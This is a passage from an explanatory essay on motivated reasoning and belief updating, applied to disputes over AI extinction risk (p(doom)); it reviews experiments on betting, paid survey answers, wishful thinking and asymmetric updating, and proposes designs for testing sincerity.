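Followers answered in private, so those who supported the prophecy only to please their friends could have chosen the later money. They didn't, so the Econlib inference would have been wrong about them. But the sample was small, and about half the people approached declined after reading the consent form. Some members of both groups thought the exercise resembled gambling or working on the Sabbath, so the strictest believers may have stayed out. The experimenters also couldn't find out whether anyone would turn down $5 million,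 because ethics rules prohibited such large sums.

### Sincere beliefs that people may have chosen

Augenblick and colleagues think followers had a "demand for beliefs", meaning they chose what to believe for the benefits of believing it. Their model adapts Pascal's wager, the argument that faith is worth having because God may reward it. In the model, someone who thinks only complete faith earns salvation may adopt complete faith and accept the drawbacks of acting on it, such as saving too little money. Someone who starts out more doubtful finds the drawbacks too great and remains a sceptic.

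If people give up money in this way to keep a belief, some should stop when it costs more. The experimenters therefore told some participants that their choice had a 6% chance of counting (four heads in a row) and others that it had a 50% chance (one head). A participant willing to take any sum above $5 could expect $79 if the choice counted, so insisting on $5 now meant giving up about $74. The expected cost of full belief was therefore about $5 at a 6% chance and $37 at a 50% chance.

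The followers' cutoffs did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The journal version by Augenblick and colleagues (2016) still describes the beliefs as "extreme, sincere" and unresponsive to price. But with 23 people split between two conditions, the study could have detected only a large effect, and $37 is a small sum to someone who believes their salvation is at stake. Augenblick and colleagues add that people may need time to respond to a new cost, or that nobody in the sample may have been close to giving up the belief.

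Augenblick and colleagues argue that the followers chose the belief. Their reasons are that the prophecy was too new for anyone to have learned it in childhood, most Christian authorities disputed it, and other Christians rejected it after hearing the same arguments. This is plausible, but the cheques are not evidence for it, because a follower who had honestly found Camping's arithmetic convincing would also have turned down the $500. They acknowledge that their measure of sincere belief does not depend on where the belief came from.

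Followers' behaviour after 21 May shows more about how they treated evidence. The researchers collected 1,538 posts from an online forum about the prophecy, from the month before and the month after that date. Two hours after the predicted start, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay suggesting that Camping had misread the time and that the Rapture would come at midnight in Jerusalem. Eight posts endorsed the idea. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the theory had ignored daylight saving time. The revisions continued until 23 May, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

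Moving a date isn't always motivated reasoning. A forecaster who spread her probability over thirty years can reasonably change her view little when one of them passes. Camping's followers had put almost all of their probability on one day, so when the prediction failed they should have lost most of their confidence in his method. But the forum is imperfect evidence about the people in the experiment. They had taken part anonymously, so nobody knows how many of them posted, and anyone who lost faith on 22 May may have stopped writing. People in the AI dispute whose predicted dates pass deserve the same scrutiny, whether they had predicted a catastrophe or an end to progress.

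### Payment for correct answers

In American political surveys, by contrast, small payments change people's answers a great deal. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) asked whether people believe these answers or give them to praise one party and criticise the other. In their first experiment, described in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), one group answered factual questions as usual, while another entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card and had a better chance of winning for each correct answer. The incentive substantially reduced the gap between the parties' answers.

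When a raffle led respondents to change their answers, Marginal Revolution took this as evidence that they hadn't believed their original ones. Caplan, writing on Bet On It, saw support for the theory from his book *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, that people are irrational about politics because their incentives to be right are so weak. The difference matters for a test of motivated reasoning. If Marginal Revolution is right, the raffle led people to report a belief they already had, whereas on Caplan's account it may have made them reason better.

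The timing supports Marginal Revolution's interpretation. Respondents had learned most of what they knew about Clinton and Reagan years before anyone offered them a gift card, and in the experiments Kunda describes, demands for accuracy did not reduce bias when they came after the information. But the raffle could also have led people to search their memories more fairly. A 2020 study by Florian Zimmermann found that payment can reduce motivated bias in recall.

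Some respondents have no belief to reveal. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) emphasised cheerleading, in which people who know the right answer deliberately give a wrong one that suits their party. Later survey researchers attribute most of the exaggeration to people who don't know the answer and guess the one that flatters their side. Bullock and colleagues also paid some respondents for answering "don't know", which gave those who didn't know a reason to say so instead of guessing.

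Suppose there are two possible answers and a correct one pays w. A Democrat thinks the answer that suits her party has a probability q of being correct, and giving it brings her a pleasure worth c. She will give it if:

q × w + c > (1 − q) × w

This simplifies to c > (1 − 2q) × w. If w is $1 and she thinks her party's answer has only a 10% chance of being right, she will abandon it unless the pleasure of giving it is worth more than 80 cents. If she has no idea which answer is right, q is 50%, and the slightest pleasure is enough to make her give her party's answer, however large w is. Now suppose "don't know" pays 60 cents. With q still at 50%, her party's answer is worth 50 cents plus the pleasure, so she will admit ignorance unless the pleasure is worth more than 10 cents.

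Ordinary payments for accuracy can leave a gap between groups' answers that looks like sincere disagreement but is partly guesswork. Researchers still dispute how much of the original gap was belief, cheering for one's own side or guessing. Estimates of p(doom) probably have the same problem, since many people may have no settled number in mind. Surveys that require a percentage don't let them answer "don't know", though that is a reasonable answer to a question about extinction.

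Payments changed the partisans' answers but not the followers' choices. This is encouraging for tests of sincerity, because such a test would be useless if everyone abandoned their stated beliefs for money, or if nobody did. But neither study manipulated what people wanted to believe, so neither could isolate the effect of a motive.

### Wishful thinking under threat

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, gave people a motive by threatening them with a mild electric shock. In the first of five experiments, 60 participants in Amsterdam repeatedly saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to report whether it leaned left or right. The experimenters told them beforehand which direction was dangerous. If the pattern leaned that way, the participant had a one-in-three chance of receiving the shock within eight seconds, whatever answer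 they gave.

Since a wrong answer couldn't prevent a shock, participants earned the most by reporting the pattern as accurately as possible. They correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patterns and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. This difference of about 4 percentage points is the measure of wishful thinking, and it rose to about 8 points for the hardest patterns. The dangerous direction changed during the experiment, so a habit of answering "left" can't explain the difference.

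Participants also stated how confident they were, and could win either €1 or €20 under a scheme that rewarded them for reporting their confidence honestly. Raising the prize to €20 reduced wishful thinking by about 1.4 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Another experiment replaced the shocks with losses of money and recruited 221 people online. Wishful thinking was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn £0.10 and 17.0 points when it could earn £8. Participants offered the larger bonus were right 60.3% of the time on patterns that threatened a loss, compared with 71.2% when no loss was possible. The difference cost them about £0.87 in expected winnings, or roughly ten minutes' pay on the recruitment site.

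When the bonus was larger, participants took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but concentrating harder can't help much once the pattern has disappeared. Engelmann and colleagues therefore gave 407 people a task in which effort would help. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, which left time to count them. A larger bonus improved accuracy by 1.6 points. It had little effect on wishful thinking overall, but reduced it among people who said they sometimes counted the dots. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias.

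People chose whether to count, so those who counted may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the experiments suggest that payment reduces wishful thinking when it leads people to collect better evidence, and otherwise has no effect. Engelmann and colleagues review several earlier studies that are consistent with this. Payments of up to $50 did not correct football fans' excessive optimism about their own team, which suggests that the fans weren't just expressing support. Payments also did not reduce people's optimism about bad events in their own lives, or stop debaters from persuading themselves of the side they were arguing.

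People who study AI risk can gather more arguments, but they can't settle the question by counting something. If someone's p(doom) is already a product of motivated reasoning, offering a reward for accuracy may send them back to the literature, where the evidence is ambiguous enough to support the conclusion they prefer. In these experiments, wishful thinking was strongest when the evidence was most ambiguous.

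The shock experiment fits the suspicion that sceptics underestimate the risk because the possibility frightens them, but it doesn't test whether people who have built careers around a danger exaggerate it. Some participants also consistently leaned towards the threatening answer rather than the safe one. In a further experiment with 600 people, wishful thinking was about 14 points when participants stood to lose money. When they stood to gain the same amount, they leaned about 5 points towards the disappointing answer. Engelmann and colleagues warn that the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. Forming a belief about the fate of humanity is very different from identifying stripes seen briefly.

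### Interpreting a yes or a no

Suppose Carol, the observer from the earlier examples, hears a man say that AI will probably cause human extinction within ten years. She thinks there is a 40% chance that he reasons from evidence, 40% that he is sincere but motivated, and 20% that he doesn't believe it. He then backs his claim with money in a well-designed private test. If a sincere person would do so 90% of the time, whatever the source of the belief, and a pretender 10% of the time, the chance that he is pretending falls to about 3%, and the other two possibilities rise to about 49% each. Carol has learned that he probably means it, but the test hasn't helped her tell whether his belief comes from evidence or motivated reasoning.

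A sceptic who bets a large sum on human survival passes the same test. He probably isn't just trying to look level-headed in front of his colleagues, but he may still have reached his low estimate of the risk by avoiding a frightening thought.

A refusal is harder to interpret because sincere people may also turn down poor terms, as with Caplan's prepaid bets. If 90% of sincere people and 10% of pretenders would accept an offer, a refusal multiplies the odds that someone is pretending by nine (0.9/0.1). If the terms are so poor that only 10% of sincere people and 5% of pretenders would accept, a refusal multiplies those odds by only about 1.06 (0.95/0.9).

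### A better betting test

Researchers can adapt Augenblick and colleagues' design to AI by offering participants a choice between money now and a larger sum that a trusted institution would pay them in ten years. Participants would never owe anything, so they could not default and would not need to post collateral. They should choose in private, because people can make public bets for publicity.

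The four-week delay would have to go. Take a comparison group with no fear of AI that is indifferent between $5 now and either $7 in four weeks or $10 in ten years. Here are the cutoffs for people who differ from that group only in their p(doom), assuming that the risk is constant over the decade:

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Cutoff for payment in four weeks | Cutoff for payment in ten years |
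|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $7.00 | $10.01 |
| 10% | $7.01 | $11.11 |
| 50% | $7.04 | $20.00 |
| 80% | $7.09 | $50.00 |

Even over ten years, sincerely believing the risk is 10% raises the cutoff by only about a ninth, which would be impossible to detect in one person. A comparison between groups might reveal it. If cutoffs within each group typically vary by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, the experimenters would need roughly 360 people per group for an 80% chance of distinguishing a group that puts the risk at 10% from one that puts it at 0.1%. They would need only a handful per group if the first group put the risk at 80%. The groups would have to be similar in age, income and patience, which is harder to arrange for AI researchers and their critics than for two Christian congregations.

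The stakes should vary too, from a few dollars to sums that would hurt to lose. Someone who doesn't hold the belief they profess may pay $5 to keep up appearances but not $5,000. The experimenters would also need to ask about access to credit and hopes of AI-driven wealth, since both would affect this choice as they affect prepaid bets and saving.

All of this would improve the test of sincerity. To test motive, experimenters would have to change what people want to believe while keeping the evidence the same, as Engelmann and colleagues did with their shocks. They could give each participant $100 and ask how likely some AI-related event is to happen within a year. Half the participants, chosen at random, would lose $50 if the event happened, and the other half would lose $50 if it didn't. If both groups read the same material, any systematic difference between their forecasts would have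 to come from the stakes.

Paying participants for accuracy would complicate the result, because they could hedge against a loss by predicting it, which would make them look less prone to wishful thinking than they are. The experiment would also measure only the influence of a $50 loss, because experimenters can't randomly assign people ten-year careers in AI safety or published predictions that AI would stall.

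## How asymmetric updating is measured in experiments

Asymmetric updating means giving equally strong evidence different weight depending on whether it is welcome, which violates Bayes' rule. Someone who gave more weight to welcome news about AI would drift towards the p(doom) she preferred, even if she read everything both sides wrote.

To detect the drift, an experimenter has to know how strong the evidence is. Nobody knows that for an event like the break-in at Hugging Face, so psychologists and economists have looked for asymmetric updating in the laboratory, mostly with signals whose reliability they can set.

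### Separate weights for good and bad news

In the standard design, the experimenter asks a participant how likely some claim is, for example that she scored in the top half on a test. He then gives her a signal that is right a known fraction of the time, q, and asks again. After several rounds with many participants, he estimates three numbers from the changes in their log-odds:

after good news: new log-odds = δ × old log-odds + γ_good × log(q / (1 − q))

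after bad news: new log-odds = δ × old log-odds − γ_bad × log(q / (1 − q))

Good news means a signal in favour of the answer she would like to be true. For a Bayesian, δ, γ_good and γ_bad all equal 1. If δ is below 1, she gives too little weight to her prior belief. If γ_good and γ_bad are equal but below 1, she is conservative, meaning she updates too little on both good and bad news. If they differ, she updates asymmetrically.

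Suppose signals are right two times in three, so a good one doubles the odds and a bad one halves them. A Bayesian who starts at 50% rises to 67% after good news, then returns to 50% after bad news. Someone also starting at 50% who gives bad news half weight divides her odds by the square root of 2, about 1.41, instead of 2. After one signal of each kind, her odds are 1.41 to 1, or 59%, although the two signals would cancel out for a Bayesian.

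| | γ_good | γ_bad | After one good signal | After one of each | After ten of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Conservative | ½ | ½ | 59% | 50% | 50% |
| Discounts bad news | 1 | ½ | 67% | 59% | 97% |
| Discounts good news | ½ | 1 | 59% | 41% | 3% |

The regression uses log-odds because percentage points can mislead. A Bayesian who starts at 10% rises to 18% after a signal in favour of the claim and falls to 5% after an equally strong signal against it. She moves 8 points up or 5 points down even though she is unbiased. Many people's p(doom) is in this range, so anyone who compares the raw sizes of their updates will find asymmetries even when there is no bias.

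### Intelligence and beauty

The best-known evidence of asymmetric updating concerns people's opinions of themselves. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Mobius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) gave 656 undergraduates an IQ test and asked each how likely they were to be in the top half. Each student then received four signals, each correct 75% of the time, and gave a new estimate after every one.

To encourage honesty, the experimenters used a variant of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which was also used to elicit the cutoffs of Camping's followers. They asked each student for the number x at which she would be indifferent between an x% chance of a prize and getting the prize if she was in the top half.

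On average, the students revised their beliefs only 35% as much as a Bayesian would have. Those who received positive feedback revised 15% more than those who received negative feedback. If we treat these figures as weights in the regression, two signals of each kind would take a student from 50% to about 53%, so the bias is much milder than in the table. Still, students who had two positive and two negative signals, and so had learned nothing, ended up significantly more confident than they began.

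Mobius and colleagues found evidence against poor reasoning alone as the explanation for this. High scorers on the test were just as conservative and asymmetric as low scorers, and when students judged the performance of a "robot" instead of their own, their updating was much closer to Bayes' rule. The journal version of *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022) also reports that conservatism and asymmetry were both much weaker when the students' egos weren't involved.

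The theory behind the experiment gives a reason why the two biases, discounting bad news and responding less to all news, might go together. Someone who enjoys thinking well of herself can keep her opinion of herself high by discounting bad news. But this also makes her opinion rise further after a lucky run of good news, and she may then take on a task that is beyond her ability. She can reduce this risk by responding less to all news. On this account, a person who barely changes her beliefs after any news may also have a motive for doing so.

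About 10% of the students were willing to pay to avoid learning how they had done, and the less confident ones were more likely to do so. The regression can't detect this avoidance because the experimenter gives every participant the signal. In ordinary life, a person can avoid bad news about their view of AI by never reading the other side's arguments, so they have no need to underweight it.

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, asked participants about their intelligence and beauty. After good news, participants updated fairly close to Bayes' rule. After bad news, they largely ignored the strength of the evidence, responded far less predictably, and became averse to further information. In a neutral control, the direction of the signal made no difference. This pattern is less regular than a constant half weight on bad news, but it also suggests that people handle unwelcome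 evidence worse.

### Illness and robbery

Fears about AI concern the future, so a study of future misfortunes seems more relevant than studies of people's looks or IQ. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues (2011) asked people how likely they were to suffer events such as Alzheimer's disease or a robbery, told them the average risk for people like them, and then asked again. People changed their estimates more when the news was good than when it was bad, as Coutts (2018) recounts in *Good news and bad news are still news*. Participants had no financial incentive to be accurate, because researchers would have had to wait decades to see who got Alzheimer's.

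Shah and colleagues (2016) objected that this design can produce asymmetry in unbiased people. An average implies different things for different people, depending on what each person had thought the average was and what she knows about herself, so it isn't a signal of known reliability.

Take three people who all have good reason to put their own odds of an illness at half the average odds, perhaps because nobody in their families has had it. They differ only in their guesses about the average. The experimenter tells all three that it is 25%, and each of them applies Bayes' rule correctly:

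| Guess at the average | Own risk before | Experimenter's label | Own risk after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | Bad news | 14% | +3 points |
| 30% | 18% | Bad news | 14% | −3 points |
| 50% | 33% | Good news | 14% | −19 points |

The experimenter labels the news by comparing the 25% with each person's estimate of her own risk, which mislabels it for the second person. She had expected a higher average, so the figure is good news for her, and she is right to lower her estimate. But because 25% is above 18%, she is recorded as having heard bad news and moved the wrong way. The average response to "bad news" is then about zero and the response to "good news" is 19 points, so the three people appear strongly optimistic when they are not.

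Errors involving people who have reason to think themselves at low risk could cancel out if as many people had reason to think themselves at high risk. But for many illnesses and accidents, a small number of people carry much of the risk, so most people are right to think they are below average. Experimenters can guard against this problem by also asking people to estimate the average risk, and by including pleasant events, for which the same arithmetic would make people look pessimistic. Sharot and others have defended the original finding, so the dispute is unresolved.

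A study of p(doom) could easily repeat the mistake by telling people the median expert's estimate and measuring how far they moved towards it. How far each person should move depends on what she had thought the experts believed and on why her own estimate differed from theirs.

### Dice, weather and money

Coutts avoided the problem by using signals of known reliability. He recruited 326 people at New York University and asked them about four events. Two were dice rolls, the third was whether the participant had guessed New York's average temperature on a random past day to within five degrees, and the fourth was whether she had scored in the top 15% on a quiz. Before each event, she drew a token from a bag to decide, with even odds, whether she would win an extra $80 if the event had happened. News about the dice or the weather was therefore good or bad when the $80 was at stake and neutral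 when it wasn't.

Signals came from three cartoon gremlins. Two always told the truth and one always lied, and participants heard from one at random. The signals were therefore right two times in three, as in the worked example. These are the weights that people gave them:

| | Signals that the event happened | Signals that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Participant has a stake | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Participant has no stake | 0.58 | 0.81 |

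People with something to gain gave more weight to bad news than to good (top row), but people treated neutral news in almost the same way (bottom row). The difference between the rows is well within what chance would produce (p = 0.55), so these results give little evidence of pessimism.

Something other than motive must explain the asymmetry. All four events were unlikely, so 63% of the signals were negative, and the tendency to give negative signals more weight was stronger among participants who had seen more of them. Coutts calls this a new variety of confirmation bias. Conservatism, or updating too little, also appeared without any motive. Participants didn't change their estimate after 41% of the signals, and only 9% of participants changed it every time. This weakens the suggestion that people who barely respond to news about AI are protecting a belief.

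The conclusion also depends on which comparison an experiment uses. About 30% of the participants judged a randomly chosen partner's quiz score instead of their own. People were more asymmetric about their own scores than about a partner's, and with only that comparison, an experimenter would have attributed the difference to ego. But they were about as asymmetric about dice as about their own scores. The IQ experiment used only the robot for comparison, so its result is open to a similar doubt, although the asymmetry there favoured good news.

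Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, studied beliefs that had no bearing on participants' self-image. He showed 222 people in London and Berlin two computerised urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with five red and three blue. A virtual die selected one of the urns, and participants knew the chance of each, which varied between rounds from one in six to five in six. They then saw five draws with replacement from the selected urn and stated a probability after each draw. For some participants, the mostly blue urn was worth £10 and the other 10p. For the rest, both were worth 10p.

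A stake of this kind gives people a reason to hedge. Someone who will get £10 if the urn is blue can report a lower probability of blue than she believes, so that she earns more for accuracy if the urn is red. Barron measured how much each participant hedged by asking for 20 probabilities that have a known answer, such as the chance that a random number between 1 and 100 will be 75 or less, and corrected the participant's other reports accordingly.

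On average, people's updating was close to Bayes' rule, with no significant difference between the weights on good and bad news. Barron also compared people who started with the same probability and saw equally strong evidence, which was good news for some, bad for others and neutral for the rest. None of the 45 comparisons showed a significant difference at the 5% level. He also found no sizeable group of optimists whose bias could have been cancelled out in the average by a group of pessimists.

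Coutts offered $80 and got the same result, which suggests that the problem wasn't just that £10 is too little to bias people's reasoning. Wanting money may be a weaker motive than wanting to be clever. Another possibility is that coloured balls leave people little room to deceive themselves, since Engelmann and colleagues did find wishful thinking about small sums of money when the evidence was a pattern that people had barely seen. Like that pattern, the evidence about AI leaves more room for self-deception than the balls do.

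Thaler counts three studies in which people responded more to good news than to bad, including Eil and Rao's and one by Mobius and colleagues. He counts five that don't support this, including Coutts's and Barron's. He thinks the mixed results are partly due to the standard design, because a modest bias is hard to detect when people respond too little to every signal for reasons unrelated to motive.

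### Messages that tell a Bayesian nothing

Thaler's own design removes the useful information from the signal, so a Bayesian has no reason to respond to it. In one question, he tells participants that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asks them for the rate in 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. Thaler assumed that Republicans would prefer a high answer and Democrats a low one.

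Each participant first gives her median, the number that she thinks the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. She earns 100 points minus the distance between her guess and the truth, and more points give her a better chance of a $10 bonus. Raising her guess by one gains her a point if the answer is higher and loses her a point if it is lower, so she does best by stating her median, where the two are equally likely.

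The participant then reads a message saying either that the answer is greater than her guess or that it is less. The message comes at random from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. She isn't told which source sent it, and she estimates how likely it is to have come from True News.

Suppose a woman guesses 50 and reads that the answer is greater than 50. True News would send this message if the answer were above 50, and Fake News would send it if the answer were below:

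P("greater" | True News) = P(answer above 50) = ½

P("greater" | Fake News) = P(answer below 50) = ½

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message can't change her view of the source. The same is true of the message "less than 50". If she began by thinking the two sources equally likely, she should answer 50% in both cases.

This works only because 50 is her median. If she thought the answer had an 80% chance of being above 50, she should rate the "greater" message 80% likely to come from True News.

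In the equation with a motive term, the log likelihood ratio is now zero. Conservatism and any habit of treating good and bad news differently only change the weight on that ratio, so the product is still zero. If people trust the message they would like to be true more than the other one, the motive term is the natural explanation.

Thaler asked Americans online nine political questions on subjects including crime, refugees, climate change and gun laws, and 987 of them passed his checks on attention and understanding. They rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The gap was significant on eight of the nine questions taken separately. The odds people gave of a message being true were about 1.45 times as high when it suited their party as when it didn't.

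Ratings for neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so people were both too trusting of welcome messages and too suspicious of unwelcome ones. The gap was wider among strong partisans, but education, age and gender made little difference. People also favoured messages saying they had done better on the quiz than they had guessed.

On the political questions, participants trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News. Their guesses tended to err in the direction they wanted to believe, so the truth was more often unwelcome. For example, if a Republican has guessed too high a murder rate, True News tells him that the answer is lower than his guess, which he doesn't want to hear, and Fake News tells him that it is higher.

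Thaler considered several explanations other than motivated reasoning. Participants might have reported something other than their median, but the results were similar among those whose stated ranges were symmetrical around their guess, for whom the mean and median should be about the same. They might also have skewed their first guess to make the second question easier, but they did no better or worse in the first round, before they knew the second question was coming, than in later rounds.

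Expressive responding is the alternative explanation that matters most for disputes about AI. Partisans may have said they trusted messages that suited their party only to show support for it. Thaler let half of the participants revise their original guess, and they were more likely to follow a message that suited their party. Expressive responding would not by itself explain this, because a Bayesian who merely enjoys giving partisan answers would already have given one as her first guess and would have no reason to move further in that direction.

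It is harder to exclude the possibility that people made a hasty first guess that was less partisan than their real opinion, then thought more carefully when the message appeared. Thaler found that they spent about 15 seconds on the page whether or not the message favored their party, which is some evidence against this explanation. He repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and a preregistered plan, and the main results held.

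### Good news about other people

The political results don't show what makes a belief attractive. Believing it might make a person feel better, or it might help her win arguments and think well of herself and her side. Thaler (2024), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tried to separate these explanations by asking about matters that are cheering or depressing but have little to do with the participant. One question was what percentage of children with a form of leukaemia survive for at least five years. Others concerned infant mortality, deaths in armed conflict, global poverty and other people's happiness.

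The procedure was the same, with 1,521 participants and 5,692 ratings, including some from political questions whose answers were also good or bad news for the country. People rated good news as 57.5% likely to be true on average and bad news as 57.8%. The table gives the gaps after statistical adjustment. The performance figure comes from comparing different participants, since each of them answered only one question about performance:

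| Welcome because | Extra trust in the welcome message | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| It is good news about the world | −0.2 points | 0.7 |
| It suits the participant's party | 5.3 points | 0.8 |
| It says the participant did well | 8.5 points | 2.7 |

The study was large enough for its null result to be informative. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 points in favour of bad news to 1.2 points in favour of good news, which rules out an effect even a third as large as the political one. The design can also detect motivated reasoning, since it did so for party and performance in the same experiments.

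People whose first guesses were too optimistic did not trust good news more, which suggests that the average isn't hiding optimists and pessimists who cancel each other out. By contrast, people whose guesses favoured their party did trust party-friendly news more. The only clear exception among the individual questions was global poverty, where people put 11 points more trust in the message that poverty was worse than they had guessed. Thaler suspects that comparisons with other people, or politics, affected that answer.

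Thaler also checked whether people care enough about leukaemia statistics to feel anything about them. He asked 167 other people whether such news makes people happier, and 69% said that people are happier to hear good news. He asked another 303 whether people distort their reasoning to believe good news. Of these, 36% expected a distortion towards good news, 30% towards bad news, and the rest expected neither. These answers are weak evidence because they are opinions about how other people think, but they fit the idea that people can find a belief pleasant without distorting their reasoning to keep it.

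Participants were no quicker to doubt bad news than good news about children dying of leukaemia, even though the subject is horrible. This is a problem for the common explanation that people are sceptical about AI risk because human extinction is too horrible to believe. Anyone who accuses sceptics of denial therefore needs to identify something more than the unpleasantness of the idea. Participants also showed no general preference for bad news, which is equally a problem for the claim that people concerned about AI risk are simply drawn to it.

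The null result doesn't rule out motivated reasoning among sceptics, however. The questions were about strangers, while an AI catastrophe would also kill the person estimating its probability. Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking in people who faced an electric shock themselves. Participants also didn't have to act on their answers to the leukaemia question, whereas someone who accepts that AI might kill everyone may feel obliged to change jobs, give up shares or admit that an old article was wrong.

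Loyalty to a side is a better-supported suspected source of bias, and it can favour alarming beliefs. A Republican who trusts the message that murders rose under Obama wants to have been right about Obama, even though he doesn't want more murders. If opinions about AI risk come to mark which camp a person belongs to, we should expect the same bias in how concerned people react when a model misbehaves and in how sceptics react when a predicted disaster doesn't happen.

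## Asymmetric updating about AI risk

When people disagree about a danger to everyone, loyalty to a side can make alarming news welcome, as a study of climate change suggests. In *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2016) gave Americans good or bad news about future warming. People who doubted man-made climate change revised their forecasts after good news but not after bad, while those who strongly believed in it revised theirs much more after bad news than after good.

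### Good and bad news about the climate

*How do People Really Think about Climate Change?* (Sunstein, 2018) describes how the researchers recruited 302 volunteers online and asked whether they supported the Paris climate agreement, whether man-made climate change was happening and whether they were environmentalists. The researchers sorted people by their answers into strong, moderate and weak believers. Everyone read that many scientists expected warming of up to 6°F, then gave their own estimate.

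The researchers then asked each person to assume that prominent scientists had just reassessed the evidence. A randomly chosen group read that the outlook was far better than previously thought, with 1 to 5 degrees of warming likely. The others read that it was far worse, with 7 to 11 degrees likely.

| Belief in man-made climate change | First estimate | Change after good news | Change after bad news |
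|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6.3°F | −0.9 | Nearly +2 |
| Moderate | 5.9°F | About −1.5 | About +1.5 |
| Weak | 3.6°F | About −1 | About 0 |

The good and bad news weren't equally far from what each group already thought. The middle of the bad-news range was 5.4 degrees above the weak believers' average, while the middle of the good-news range was only 0.6 below it. An unbiased person might doubt a report so far from her own view, especially an imaginary one. This explains less about the strong believers, who moved about twice as far in response to the bad news, even though it was 2.7 degrees from their average and the good news was 3.3.

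The researchers repeated the study without telling people about the 6-degree figure. This time, weak believers changed their estimates by 1.4 degrees after bad news and 1.85 degrees after good news. Strong believers changed theirs by 2.3 degrees after bad news and 1.4 degrees after good news. Each group still responded more to the same kind of news as in the original study, but weak believers no longer ignored bad news.

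Sunstein also offers an explanation that doesn't involve a motive. An imaginary participant, Joe, gives 5 degrees a probability of 10%, 6 degrees 30% and 7 degrees 20%, with the rest spread thinly over other values. Asked for a single figure, he gives the most likely one, 6. Suppose that a report doubles the weight he gives to the figure it names. A report of 7 degrees raises that figure's weight from 20 to 40, above the 30 for 6 degrees, so his answer rises to 7. A report of 5 degrees raises that figure's weight only from 10 to 20, so he still says 6. Joe looks biased towards alarm even though he treated both reports alike. The researchers recorded only each person's single figure, not the probabilities behind it, so they can't exclude this explanation. Thaler makes the same criticism when he says that the study doesn't fully rule out Bayesian updating.

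If the asymmetry does come from motive, an experimenter testing beliefs about AI can't classify news as good or bad just by asking whether the outcome it points to is good. News of less warming is good for the planet, but it also means a strong believer was wrong to be so alarmed. Evidence that an AI system deceives its makers is bad for everyone's prospects, but it may still be welcome to someone who has spent ten years predicting it.

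The climate study also can't separate what people want to be true from what they already expect, because strong believers expected a lot of warming and had a stake in being right. BloombergQuint's *How 'Desirability Bias' Weakens Democracy* (2018) describes an election study that did separate them, because some voters expected their own candidate to lose. Those voters were still more likely to revise their forecasts when the polls favoured the candidate they wanted. The equivalent group in the AI dispute might be people with a high p(doom) who own a lot of shares in AI companies.

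There seems to be no published experiment of this kind about AI risk, though a small one could easily have been missed. The remaining evidence is the estimates people have given in public.

### Rules that hold for any evidence

A researcher could collect the p(doom) estimates someone gave over several years and see how they changed after important events. The estimates would have to be for the same outcome by the same date. A forecast for "the next ten years" made in 2023 covers a different period from one made in 2026, so the two could differ even if the person hadn't changed their mind.

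Nobody knows how strong most of the evidence was, so the researcher can't work out how far each person should have moved. But some rules hold whatever the evidence is. Suppose Alice is about to learn some news. Her probability today has to be the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each piece of news is:

p = P(news 1) × p₁ + P(news 2) × p₂ + …

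Here p₁ is her probability after news 1. The equation adds up the chances of each possible piece of news being followed by the catastrophe. If Alice said 10% today but expected her probability tomorrow to average 15%, she would already have reason to say 15%. A rational person's expected future probability therefore equals her present one, which is called the martingale property.

Alice may still be able to predict which way she will move. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a person who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. That person can be 99% sure that she will become more confident. She will probably gain one percentage point, but there is a 1% chance that she will lose 99, so her expected change is zero.

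The property limits how often people should change their minds by a large amount. Say Alice is at 10%, and let q be the chance that she ever reaches 50%. Imagine that she stops updating as soon as she does. She then finishes at 50% or more with probability q, and otherwise finishes no lower than zero, so her expected final probability is at least q × 50%. It also has to equal 10%, which gives:

q ≤ 10% / 50% = 20%

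If she is sure that she will never fall below 5%, the limit is lower still, at about 11%. The same calculation applies to people who are almost certain of catastrophe, using their probability of survival:

| p(doom) now | p(doom) later | Greatest chance of ever getting there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 20% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 1% |

The bottom row starts from Yampolskiy's figure. If that figure is his considered probability, he should be at least 99% sure that nothing will ever lower it to 99%.

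### Why one path proves little

If Alice's estimate rises from 10% to 50%, she should have given that rise at most a 20% chance beforehand. Events that unlikely are common. Out of a hundred honest people who start at 10% and have separate sources of evidence, about twenty could end up at 50%, and a critic looking for suspicious conversions would find those twenty.

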